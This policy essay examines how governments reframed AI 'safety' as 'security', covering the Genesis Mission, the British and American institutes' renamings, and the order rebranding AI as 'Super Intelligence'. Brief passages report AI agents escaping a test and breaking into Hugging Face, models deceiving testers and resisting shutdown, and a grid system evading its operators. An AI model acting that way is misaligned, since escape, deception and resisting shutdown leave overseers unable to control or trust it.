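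Genesis applies AI to science, and the order does not set up a central team to build AGI. Genesis is therefore not the programme the commission recommended.

The order's protections concern information. It requires cybersecurity, controls on classified material and vetting of the platform's users. It doesn't ask anyone to study whether AI agents do what their operators intend, and the department's annual report to the president need not cover the subject. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that his teams use AI to attack their own systems and to defend them. This is preparation for cyberattacks, though it might also reveal a badly behaved model. At a think tank in February 2026, Gil acknowledged that many people in AI worried about scaling these systems up so quickly. He expected results in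 fusion or quantum computing to win them over, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). (The administration's Action Plan did recommend research on interpretability and control, so the omission from this order does not show that the administration had rejected such work.)

The Genesis Mission began with a comparison to the Manhattan Project. Officials announced no new funding at the launch, the Daily Herald's *Trump allies urge focus on workers as White House boosts AI development* reported. In December the Energy Department announced $320 million for AI development to support the mission, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission*. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes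 a further $159 million awarded in October 2026 to 12 projects, including a simulation of a fusion device, the design of enzymes, and microchips that can withstand radiation. By then the first year's portfolio had reached 297 projects.

FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that by November 2026 about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had committed $2.5 billion, partly in computing power and access to their models. Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft capped funding for Genesis-related work at about $468 million. Gil said that funding limited the mission. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he also denied reports that his office was diverting other research money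 to it.

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) estimates that the original Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American GDP each year, which would be $100 billion a year now. This is far higher than Hammond's $24 billion because it scales the cost to the size of the economy. The Senate's ceiling is less than 0.5% of the $100 billion.

### Why the comparison was easy to turn

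The name "Manhattan Project" implies an enemy. In 1942 it was Germany, and an American official in 2024 would think of China without prompting. Hammond's proposal had no such enemy, and one of its purposes was to stop American companies racing one another. The original project also shows how little news about a rival affects a race, since work on the bomb continued after Germany surrendered.

Secrecy is easy to redirect from safety to competition because the same building can serve either purpose. Hammond wanted isolated data centres to contain dangerous AI, while Aschenbrenner wanted secure sites mainly to protect against Chinese spies. The buildings could be nearly identical, but a site designed only against spies would not need to admit the outside researchers whom Hammond wanted to study the models.

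People also remember the Manhattan Project as a success because it produced a working weapon. Hammond's project would have succeeded if it had produced good evidence that AI development should stop, but readers couldn't tell that from the comparison. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) tried to address this by proposing a "San Francisco Project" with the same urgency but aimed at making AI safe "rather than building a weapon". Politicians tend to repeat only the name, without the sentence needed to explain this difference.

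The history that Aschenbrenner tells shows a less obvious problem with citing the Manhattan Project to warn a government about a powerful technology, because in that case the government agreed with the warning and built the technology. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that an atomic bomb was possible and drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Officials were slow to respond, but they built the bomb once they took the warning seriously.

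Chessen and Martell, a former diplomat and a former Pentagon AI chief, would prefer to compare a national AGI programme to the Apollo Moon programme. Apollo was public and civilian, and they think a secret military project would destroy public trust and start a race with China, whose capacity to build power stations might help it win. Their version includes heavy investment in safety and security research. But Apollo was also a race against a rival, and the comparison changes a programme's tone more than its contents. Officials compared Genesis to Apollo when they launched it, but they didn't add any safety research.

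### Would a state project be safer?

Within a week of Wright's speech at Oak Ridge, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against treating AI as a new Manhattan Project in a paper called "Superintelligence Strategy", warning that it could backfire (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is the former head of Google, and Wang was then head of the AI company Scale AI.

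Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if China's leaders believed an American project was about to give the United States lasting dominance, they would have good reason to sabotage it, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. The United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese project. The three writers call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and want governments to rely on it to deter any state from seeking sole control. They also propose keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and building up American chip manufacturing.

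This is a stronger objection to the commission's proposal than to Hammond's, because the commission's proposal is a bid for dominance. It has little relevance to Genesis, since a platform for designing enzymes is unlikely to provoke an attack. The argument also assumes that each side can see how far the other has got and stop it in time, which is much harder with software than with missile silos.

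Defenders of a state project can reply that leaving the work to private companies is worse. Aschenbrenner argued that no company could protect its weights from a determined intelligence service, so China would soon have whatever an American company built. Proper protection would require help from the intelligence agencies to vet staff, monitor them constantly and guard the buildings. If he is right, a company's own safety measures hardly matter, because a thief can run the stolen model without them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on more than 100 interviews with people such as special forces operators and laboratory executives, takes the idea of a state project seriously but warns that one would be difficult to set up and secure.

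Hammond's air gap has also gained in relevance since OpenAI's agents escaped from their test and broke into Hugging Face.

These are good arguments for making companies accept strict security, but weaker ones for a race or even a single national project. The state already imposes secrecy on private defence firms, as Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing implies, and Hammond would have required government data centres only for the riskiest work. Neither the commission's two measures nor Trump's order would have provided the protection that makes a state project attractive. The commission's measures would have given companies money and supplies, with no mention of guards or vetting. The security rules in Trump's order cover the Genesis platform and its users, but not the models that OpenAI or Google train in their own buildings.

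### Co-optation or a common metaphor?

Hammond was one of several writers to make the comparison. The journalist Leslie (2023) used the phrase "a Manhattan Project For AI Safety" in *Better Call Geoff* days before Hammond's essay appeared, and Salon's version followed within two weeks. Hammond called "a Manhattan Project for X" a cliché of American politics. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner brought it to a wider audience.

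The Energy Department had its own reasons to use the phrase. It grew out of the Manhattan Project and runs the laboratories that came from it, as stated in Trump's order. Energy Secretary Wright could make the connection in Oak Ridge without a think tank's blog post, so independent reuse of the phrase better explains his speeches and Genesis.

Influence is more plausible in the commission's case. Its report covers events up to October 2024, four months after Aschenbrenner's essays, and both concern a national project to build AGI before China does. Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, had shared the essays on social media. Hammond posted the recommendation on X the day it came out, which shows that he was following the commission's work but not that he had shaped it. The only explicit link in the sequence is Rosenblatt's op-ed, which names the commission and Helberg, but there the borrowing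 went the other way, with an alignment advocate adopting the slogan of a race and asking for an addition to it.

Better evidence may exist in the commission's hearing transcripts or the endnotes of its full report. The commission publishes the transcripts, and 59 experts testified in 2024, so anyone can check whether a witness proposed the project and whose work they cited. The endnotes might name Aschenbrenner. Either finding would show that the commission borrowed the idea, but not that anyone co-opted it. Showing co-optation would require evidence that officials knew of the safety proposal, took the comparison from it and deliberately dropped its purpose. A draft of the Genesis order with a section on alignment crossed out would be one example.

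## What changed when governments replaced "safety" with "security"?

In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute, which Britain founded in 2023, as the AI Security Institute. He explained why he dropped the word "safety" in a letter to a parliamentary committee and in a statement to Parliament. The institute published its aims and research areas under both names, so readers can compare them to see what else it dropped.

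### Two words in English, one in Chinese

Safety usually means protection against harm in general, including unintended harm, while security means protection against an attacker. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) illustrates the difference with aviation, where engine failure is a safety problem, a passenger with a bomb is a security problem, and different people deal with each.

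Suppose an AI system balances an electricity grid. It would be a safety failure if the system misread a sensor and cut off a city, and a security failure if an intruder fed it false readings. The system might also get around its operators to keep running. Nobody would have attacked the grid, but the operators would still have to defend it against a system working against them. Loss of control therefore fits under either word, and a minister who prefers "security" can still treat it as a concern.

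Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security." The British institute's old and new names would be identical if translated with this word. When a Chinese official endorses AI *anquan*, an English translator has to decide whether the official means reliable machines, protection from enemies, or both.

### The word goes out of use

In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February that he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the theme of an earlier summit. He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit companies already in the market and paralyse a promising technology. He also attacked European rules on misinformation, contrasting protecting a child from an online predator with stopping an adult from reading an opinion the government disliked. He thus treated safety as partly a matter of censorship. The Washington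 Times (2025) quotes him as saying that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Deseret News (2025) reports that he refused to sign the summit's final statement.

The summits had been moving away from the word "safety" before he spoke. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in 2023, South Korea an AI Seoul Summit in 2024, France the AI Action Summit in 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in 2026. Shivaram (2025), reporting from Paris for NPR, began by observing that the event was becoming "less and less about safety". The network of national institutes started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

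Kyle announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference, three days after Vance's speech. The speech probably did not prompt the change, because the announcement included a joint team with the Home Office and an agreement with Anthropic, which officials could hardly have arranged in three days. The wish to get on with the new US administration may have prompted it.

Only the British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. Most of the other bodies replaced it with "action", "impact", "measurement" or, in the American case, "standards and innovation".

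### The British institute under two names

The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, describes the institute as "revitalised" but also quotes Kyle as saying that its work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, who remained the institute's chair, said that the focus had been on security from the start. Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. The release's mixed message is unsurprising, because ministers like to announce resets and staff like to hear that their projects will continue. The institute's own documents are a better guide to what changed.

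| | As the AI Safety Institute | As the AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Stated remit | To minimise surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI | To give governments a scientific understanding of the risks, and to develop and test mitigations |
| Topics dropped | Societal impacts among the main risk areas | No focus on bias or freedom of speech; human influence and societal resilience stay |
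| Loss of control | Tests of autonomous systems | Research on alignment, control and autonomy |
| Budget and staff | £100 million at the start; 23 technical researchers in early 2024 | No new totals in the announcement; a new criminal misuse team |
| Access to models | Voluntary; testing before release under way by early 2024 | Still voluntary; an instruction to test models from any country, open or closed |

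The name changed more than the wording of the remit. The AI Safety Institute's mission statement was about avoiding surprise and the AI Security Institute's is about scientific understanding, but neither mentions security.

Kyle said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and he excluded no other subjects. In 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested for societal impacts (techUK, 2024) and had appointed the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield to lead that work. The UK AI Security Institute still studies how AI could influence people's views and how society can withstand the spread of AI. So it kept most of its work on societal impacts and dropped the topics that politicians were disputing.

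The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, feared a much larger loss. On the day of the announcement, it objected that the institute would now deal only with harms that have a clear perpetrator, which it compared to worrying about who flies an aeroplane but not whether the aeroplane is safe. It pointed out that an AI system in a water utility or a financial market could do enormous damage by malfunctioning, and that AI systems had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down.

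This was a fair reading of the press release, whose examples were weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but it turned out to be a poor prediction. The UK AI Security Institute's published work on loss of control evidently continued after the renaming. Ten days after the press release, Kyle (2025) wrote to the committee that risks might come not only from malicious people but "from the models themselves", and cited the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio had led for the summits. The first grant fund under the new name offered up to £200,000 per project for work that included "oversight and control" of highly capable systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The much larger Alignment Project followed that summer. In May 2026 the institute published a report on whether people will find it harder to oversee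 AI systems as the systems improve.

The institute's list of research areas does not show how many people work on each, and it could stay the same even if half the staff moved from autonomy to crime. The AI Safety Institute had planned to grow from 23 technical researchers to between 50 and 60 by the end of 2024. Comparing each team's headcount and budget in 2024 and 2026 would show whether priorities changed.

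Kyle's instruction to test all models makes a practical difference for open models, including those from Chinese developers, because anyone can download them without asking the developer. For closed models, the institute still depends on the companies' consent, and neither the letter nor the statement to Parliament gave it a power to demand access. Companies have continued to consent. The institute's publications in 2026 include tests of the cyber-attack skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and an agreement with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The Microsoft announcement was titled "Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety" and came fifteen months after ministers removed "safety" from the institute's name.

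### The American institute loses both words

On 3 June 2025, the US Department of Commerce turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). CAISI remained part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems.

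Lutnick's attitude to security was mixed. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and on foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. But according to CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would no longer suffer from it. A company could read the statement as both an offer of help against spies and an assurance that nobody would regulate it.

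The word "demonstrable" may matter more than the name. A test can demonstrate that a model helps a novice write an attack program. It is much harder to demonstrate that a future model will evade its operators, so an agency that takes the word literally will study that danger late. (The Action Plan a month later did give CAISI a part in research on interpretability and control.)

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation and speed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie said the institute's core mission would continue under a new name, with support from both parties. MacKenzie's group wanted the institute to survive, and calling the change a continuation was a sensible way to defend the institute. Both wrote within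 about a month of the announcement, when CAISI had done very little under its new name.

### What counts of official words can show

A name is only a small part of what a government says. The discourse analysis by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, which applies 30 codes to 25 American texts, also compares individual documents. It finds that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI differs sharply from a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, a body that advised the president and Congress.

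| Share of all coded passages in the document | Biden's order, 2023 | Commission's report, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

The commission's report also refers to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to the two bodies' mandates, since a national security commission's job is to identify enemies, while a White House order on civilian technology is meant to set rules. They also consider whether Trump's administration preferred the language of threats and Biden's the language of risks, but they call the evidence inconclusive. The two explanations can't be separated here because the documents come from different kinds of body and different presidencies. Comparing two documents from the same agency, one under each president, would be a better test.

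Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, ask a related question about three governments. They gathered official texts on AI from the United States, the European Union and China for the years 2023 to 2025, and moved a window of 15 words through each collection, recording which words appeared together. They then built networks of associated words. To measure how strongly two words go together, they used normalised pointwise mutual information:

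NPMI = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both words. The result is 0 when the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 when neither appears without the other. Suppose that out of 1,000 windows, "safety" appears in 100, "health" in 50, and both in 40. By chance, 5 windows would contain both, so the words appear together eight times as often as expected. The formula gives ln 8 ÷ −ln 0.04, or about 0.65.

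| Texts | Words closest to "safety" or *anquan* | NPMI |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health; security | 0.52; 0.32 |
| United States | Robustness; reliability | 0.38; 0.34 |
| China | Stability; evaluation or testing | 0.24; 0.23 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same terms for different things. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as social infrastructure to keep stable. They call this "structural incommensurability" and think it explains why governments that agree on AI safety at a summit fail to coordinate afterwards.

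The European result is reasonably firm, but the American one is fragile. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in 15 windows of the American texts. If the window moves one word at a time, it catches each use of a word 15 times, so each of these words would have been used only once. The claim that the US government thinks of safety as an engineering property may therefore rest on one sentence. By the same calculation, "health", which appears in 975 windows of the European texts, would have been used about 65 times.

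Some of the pattern in the Chinese network comes from the language rather than the policy, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The word connects technical terms such as "model" and "data" with political ones such as "society", and Guo and Zhang take this to mean that the state doesn't distinguish technical safety from national security. Counting "safety" and "security" as one word in the English texts would make the comparison fairer, and the two are already close neighbours in the EU texts.

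Guo and Zhang acknowledge that official texts may differ from what agencies do. Their American sources include Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded on his first day in office, so the study is a poor guide to US policy since then.

### What the security frame obtained in Washington

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and then sets up the classified tests and voluntary early access that a fellow of the Federation of American Scientists later proposed to refine. Developers can ask whether a model is covered and help choose the trusted partners who receive it next. The order also creates a clearing house in which the Treasury, the security agencies and companies share information about software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs.

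In Entman's terms, the administration accepted a problem and part of a remedy that it had refused when they were framed as safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the tasks resemble those in Biden's order. The report describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as building human values into a system, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyber-attacks.

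| | Biden's order, 2023 | Agreements between NIST and two companies | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers provide | Reports on training and test results | Major new models, before and after release | Covered models, up to 30 days before trusted partners |
| Which developers | All above a set threshold | Anthropic and OpenAI | Any that volunteer |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | No | No |
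| Who leads | Civilian agencies | NIST | The Treasury, with the defence and homeland security departments |

Trump's order allows any developer to take part and involves cabinet departments, which the NIST agreements did not. It lacks the duty to report that was in Biden's order, and expressly states that it authorises no compulsory licence or clearance for a new model. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the agencies define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the danger. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearing house.

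The order's scope is also narrow, because agencies decide which models it covers by testing how well the models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that hides its aims from its developer, or helps someone make a pathogen, would not qualify on those grounds. The security framing led the administration to examine models, but mostly for the cyberattack risk it already feared.

In *Locked Down*, AI policy writer Leicht credits the order to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom small banks had alarmed about cyber-attacks. David Sacks fought the original version but won only a slight delay and a shorter review period. If this is right, the administration acted because models had become good at hacking and Bessent heard from people who were afraid of being hacked, not because advocates of AI safety changed their vocabulary. The word "security" probably made it easier for an administration that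 had mocked safety to respond, but we can't know what it would have done if the banks had complained about "safety" instead.

There are good theoretical reasons to expect a security frame to produce useful policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that a state acting to protect itself may also protect others. A government that fears bioterrorism may make developers limit what their models know about pathogens, which would benefit every country. One that fears Chinese espionage may make companies guard their models' weights, which would also keep them from criminals. Their historical example is biological weapons, which states gave up for reasons of national security before they negotiated a ban. They argue that each government's measures help the others if governments mainly fear the technology, but that each has a reason to develop AI faster if they mainly fear a rival.

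They add that much AI policy can be justified without appealing to security. Biden's order required large developers to report on their models, and governments have long required similar reporting from drug companies and aircraft makers. Defending a reporting rule as a matter of national survival may get it adopted sooner, but the same argument also supports measures that go much further.

### Secrecy and the people who decide

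Leicht had objected to this direction in March 2025, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. He saw little sign of the security takeover that many people were then predicting. Trump had just announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on computing for OpenAI, and had spoken almost entirely about its civilian uses. Private investors were already paying for rapid progress, so the state had no need to take over.

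He thought that people predicted a takeover partly because they would gain from it. Large developers could build relationships with the government that newcomers could not match, and defence contractors would win contracts. Safety advocates hoped that Republicans who would never regulate a consumer product might agree to make a strategic weapon more reliable. Others, nervous about being left behind, would then rewrite their proposals in the language of security until the prediction came true. He wrote "Quick, rename the safety institute!" three weeks after Britain had renamed its own.

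He gave five reasons for caution. Secrecy would let officials dismiss outside experts as uninformed and keep decisions from the public. Contracts and classification would be very hard to reverse. Other countries would get less access to AI, which could lead to conflict. The state might damage an industry that was doing well. And military competition could make developers less careful, increasing the danger the policy was meant to reduce.

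The first of these has stood up well. Outside researchers who suspect that the June order's classified tests miss something important cannot read them to check. Leicht reports that the administration later also refused to publish its framework for access to frontier models.

The second claim looks too strong. Leicht himself now says that officials often partly reverse these moves. His example is Anthropic's model Fable 5, which the administration took off the market with export controls and allowed back after long negotiations about its safeguards. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The civilian agency, CAISI, survived and regained influence, a return that Leicht calls "unlikely" and credits to the agency's competence.

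The Fable 5 case also makes the June order less voluntary in practice. A company may decline to show the government its next model, but it knows that the government has already removed one product from sale. Leicht expects officials to use delay more than prohibition. An agency with 30 days to examine a model can find a worrying feature, ask for another test and reply a few days late, all without a formal record that anyone blocked the release.

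By 2026 he no longer thought an opposing coalition could stop the process. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the security risks were plainly real, so he wrote that governments would take control and that the case for it was too strong to oppose directly. A reader of his earlier essay might object that he had joined the prophets. He would presumably answer that the facts had changed, which was true of cyber-attacks.

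He now proposes to spread the power out. He wants civilian agencies to keep a role and Congress to pass a law soon, even an imperfect one, because legislatures that act in the middle of a crisis tend to hand power to the executive. He favours the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte that would involve independent evaluators. If those evaluators were better at testing models than the National Security Agency, the agency could not claim that only it had the expertise. This is sensible, but the evaluators would also need access to the models and to the classified threshold, and the government could withhold at least the threshold.

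Four months after the June order, the White House and six companies signed their voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts this "self-policing" with the government scrutiny in the order. An administration that talks about security can evidently still leave the checking to the companies, which differs from the outcome Leicht fears.

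### Harms without an attacker

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the effects of AI on society, also criticised the British renaming. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), feared that the British institute would do security badly, not that it would pay too much attention to it. Companies were beginning to sell frontier models for military use, but attackers can exploit these models and extract sensitive training data from them. A few superficial tests "under the banner of security" could make such a system look ready when it was not. She wanted evaluators whom industry partnerships could not influence.

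Khlaaf had some reason to worry, because the press release that announced the institute's new name also announced an agreement to explore using Anthropic's Claude in public services. A different part of the department, the Sovereign AI unit, negotiated that agreement, but the minister responsible for both would be embarrassed if the institute found Claude unfit for public services. Testing under the old name had the same weakness, because companies could already choose whether to admit the testers. A published case of the government following the institute's advice not to use a system would answer her concern.

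Critics of the renaming disagreed about bias. The Center for AI Policy accepted that the merit of preventing it was debatable, and wanted the institute to study malfunctions. It also observed that "safety" had come to include emotional harm, which it called a highly partisan issue. A defender of Kyle's decision could say that the institute gave up a subject it had never specialised in, and so protected its work on catastrophic risk from the kind of attack Vance had made in Paris. That may be correct, but there is no comparable institute that kept working on bias and lost its funding.

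Kyle told the committee that his department would address bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination. His letter did not give either programme access to unreleased models. A new frontier model that a hospital uses to decide which patients a doctor should see first might rank women's symptoms as less urgent. The people with early access to the model no longer look for that fault, so others can look for it only once the model is on sale.

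The renaming is not the main reason these bodies pay little attention to such harms. Britain had already narrowed its interest to "frontier" models in 2023, which excluded most of the software that banks and police forces use. American police wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of facial recognition, and his case would have fallen outside the institute's work under either name. It would also fall outside the June order, since facial recognition software has no cyber-attack skills to test.

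## How did "superintelligence" become the US government's name for AI?

An order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to call facial recognition software "Super Intelligence". Researchers had used that term for almost thirty years to mean machines that nobody has built, and many of them had asked governments to prevent their development.

### The research meaning

Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία* quotes a 1998 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997 did not meet this definition because it could only play chess.

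Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term as a warning. He argued that a superintelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. For example, a machine built only to prove theorems would prove more of them if it took over more computers, and none if it were switched off.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely and controllably and the public strongly supported its development. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, this one proposed a remedy, and the three chief executives who had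 signed the earlier one did not sign it.

Companies, meanwhile, used the word for something they hoped to sell. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, named his new company Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*. The companies and their critics both used the word for a future technology, though they disagreed about whether anyone should build it.

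### Where Trump found the word

Trump had disliked the word "artificial" for more than a year. At a summit in July 2025, he proposed "genius intelligence" instead, according to Metbuat.az's *Mən süni heç nəyi sevmirəm*. On 19 September 2026, he asked his social media followers to choose between "superior intelligence", "extreme intelligence" and "supreme intelligence". "Super intelligence" was not an option, according to Știrile ProTV's *Trump a anunțat că SUA va redenumi oficial inteligența artificială*.

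Three days later he told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", and that US documents would say "super" from then on. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he also mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all" and said America must win a race with China. Shortly after the speech, an official in the State Department's bureau for international organisations emailed the bureau's staff to tell them to change every reference to AI in their documents and positions. Boston 25 News' *US diplomats told to say ‘super intelligence’* gives the email's subject line as "Change in Nomenclature AI to SI".

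Trump is unlikely to have deliberately taken the word from safety advocates, because he would then probably have included it in his poll. *‘Far bigger than internet’* in the Hindustan Times reports that he also called the technology "extreme", "superior" and "supreme" on the day he signed the order, so he seems to have chosen "super" as one superlative among several. Industry is a somewhat more likely source. Meta had been using the word for 15 months, which may have made it sound respectable, but that does not show who suggested it. The word was also in the political news, because Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had said earlier in September that they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence.

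Trump's adviser Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, used the new name at the UN Security Council on 23 September. He almost certainly knew the old meaning, but he may have thought that the president's choice left him no alternative.

This hardly counts as co-optation in Gamson's sense, because the White House had not accepted the advocates as people worth listening to. Trump called their fears a hoax, and they lost control of the word "superintelligence" without getting any of the invitations that usually come with co-optation.

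### What the order requires

The Federal Register published Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 2 October. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, sets out its terms. Executive agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes, as far as the law permits. They need not revise existing regulations, contracts and grants. Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms where the new ones apply. The order changes no statute, places no obligation on private companies and contains no penalty.

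For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same legal definition as "artificial intelligence" in 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3). Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that this covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives people define, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

A program that recommends films meets every part of this definition. It runs on a streaming company's computers, so it is machine-based. The company sets its objective, perhaps to increase the hours subscribers spend watching. The program predicts that a viewer who finished two Westerns will probably finish a third, and it recommends one. The recommendation influences a virtual environment by moving the film to the top of the viewer's screen. The program is therefore "artificial intelligence" under the statute and "Super Intelligence" under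 the order. The definition sets no standard of quality, so a program that makes poor recommendations also qualifies.

Business Today's *Trump calls people using term 'Artificial Intelligence' 'THE ENEMY'* also points out that borrowing the statutory definition does not establish that today's systems are superintelligent in the technical sense. The order makes no such claim in law, but a reader who sees "Super Intelligence" on a government website without the citation may well think it does.

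### A ban on the same word

Sanders and Casar presented their bill on 23 September, the day after Trump's speech. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or can destroy humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had opened and written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing it.

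The ban also covers systems with what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The table applies the three meanings to a few systems.

| System | Bostrom's definition | Sanders and Casar's bill | Executive Order 14434 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A film recommender | Not superintelligence | Not banned | Super Intelligence |
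| A chatbot that could help someone design a biological weapon | Not superintelligence | Banned for a precursor characteristic | Super Intelligence |
| A system that could destroy humanity but is good at little else | Not superintelligence | Banned as superintelligence | Super Intelligence |
| A system far better than the best humans in nearly every field | Superintelligence | Banned as superintelligence | Super Intelligence |

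The last column is the same in every row, so the order's term covers both the systems that frighten people and the ones that choose films. The bill also stretches the research term, though much less. Some existing models have deceived people in tests, and the new department might decide that this counts as a capacity to deceive. If so, a bill that its sponsors present as a ban on superintelligence would apply to products already on sale. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and expressed enthusiasm about medical breakthroughs.

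On the day of the bill's launch, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". To researchers, that meant refusing international control over machines that could outthink everyone alive. But the order six days later used the word to mean AI in general, and in that sense he was only refusing a global AI regulator, which the administration had opposed for some time. He also said that the government was testing new models with the leading laboratories and had legal tools against harmful uses. Someone who read only the sentence about control, with Bostrom's definition in mind, would think American policy was more reckless than it was.

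An opponent of the bill could also make the opposite misreading, quoting the order's definition to accuse Sanders of wanting to ban spam filters. The accusation would be unfair because the bill has its own definition, but Sanders would have to spend part of his speech explaining that.

The bill would also require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligent AI. American diplomats would have to propose this ban while their government already uses "super intelligence" to mean the AI on their laptops.

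Doubts about the bill's content have little to do with the words it uses. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a mandatory US pause without an international agreement.

### The definition still to come

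The order gave Kratsios 60 days to draft a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" and send it to the president. He also had to advise whether Congress should amend the existing definition of AI, widen it or replace it with the new one, and suggest matching changes to other statutes. It is unclear whether he met the deadline of 28 November. No text has been published, but the order did not say whether the proposal would be made public.

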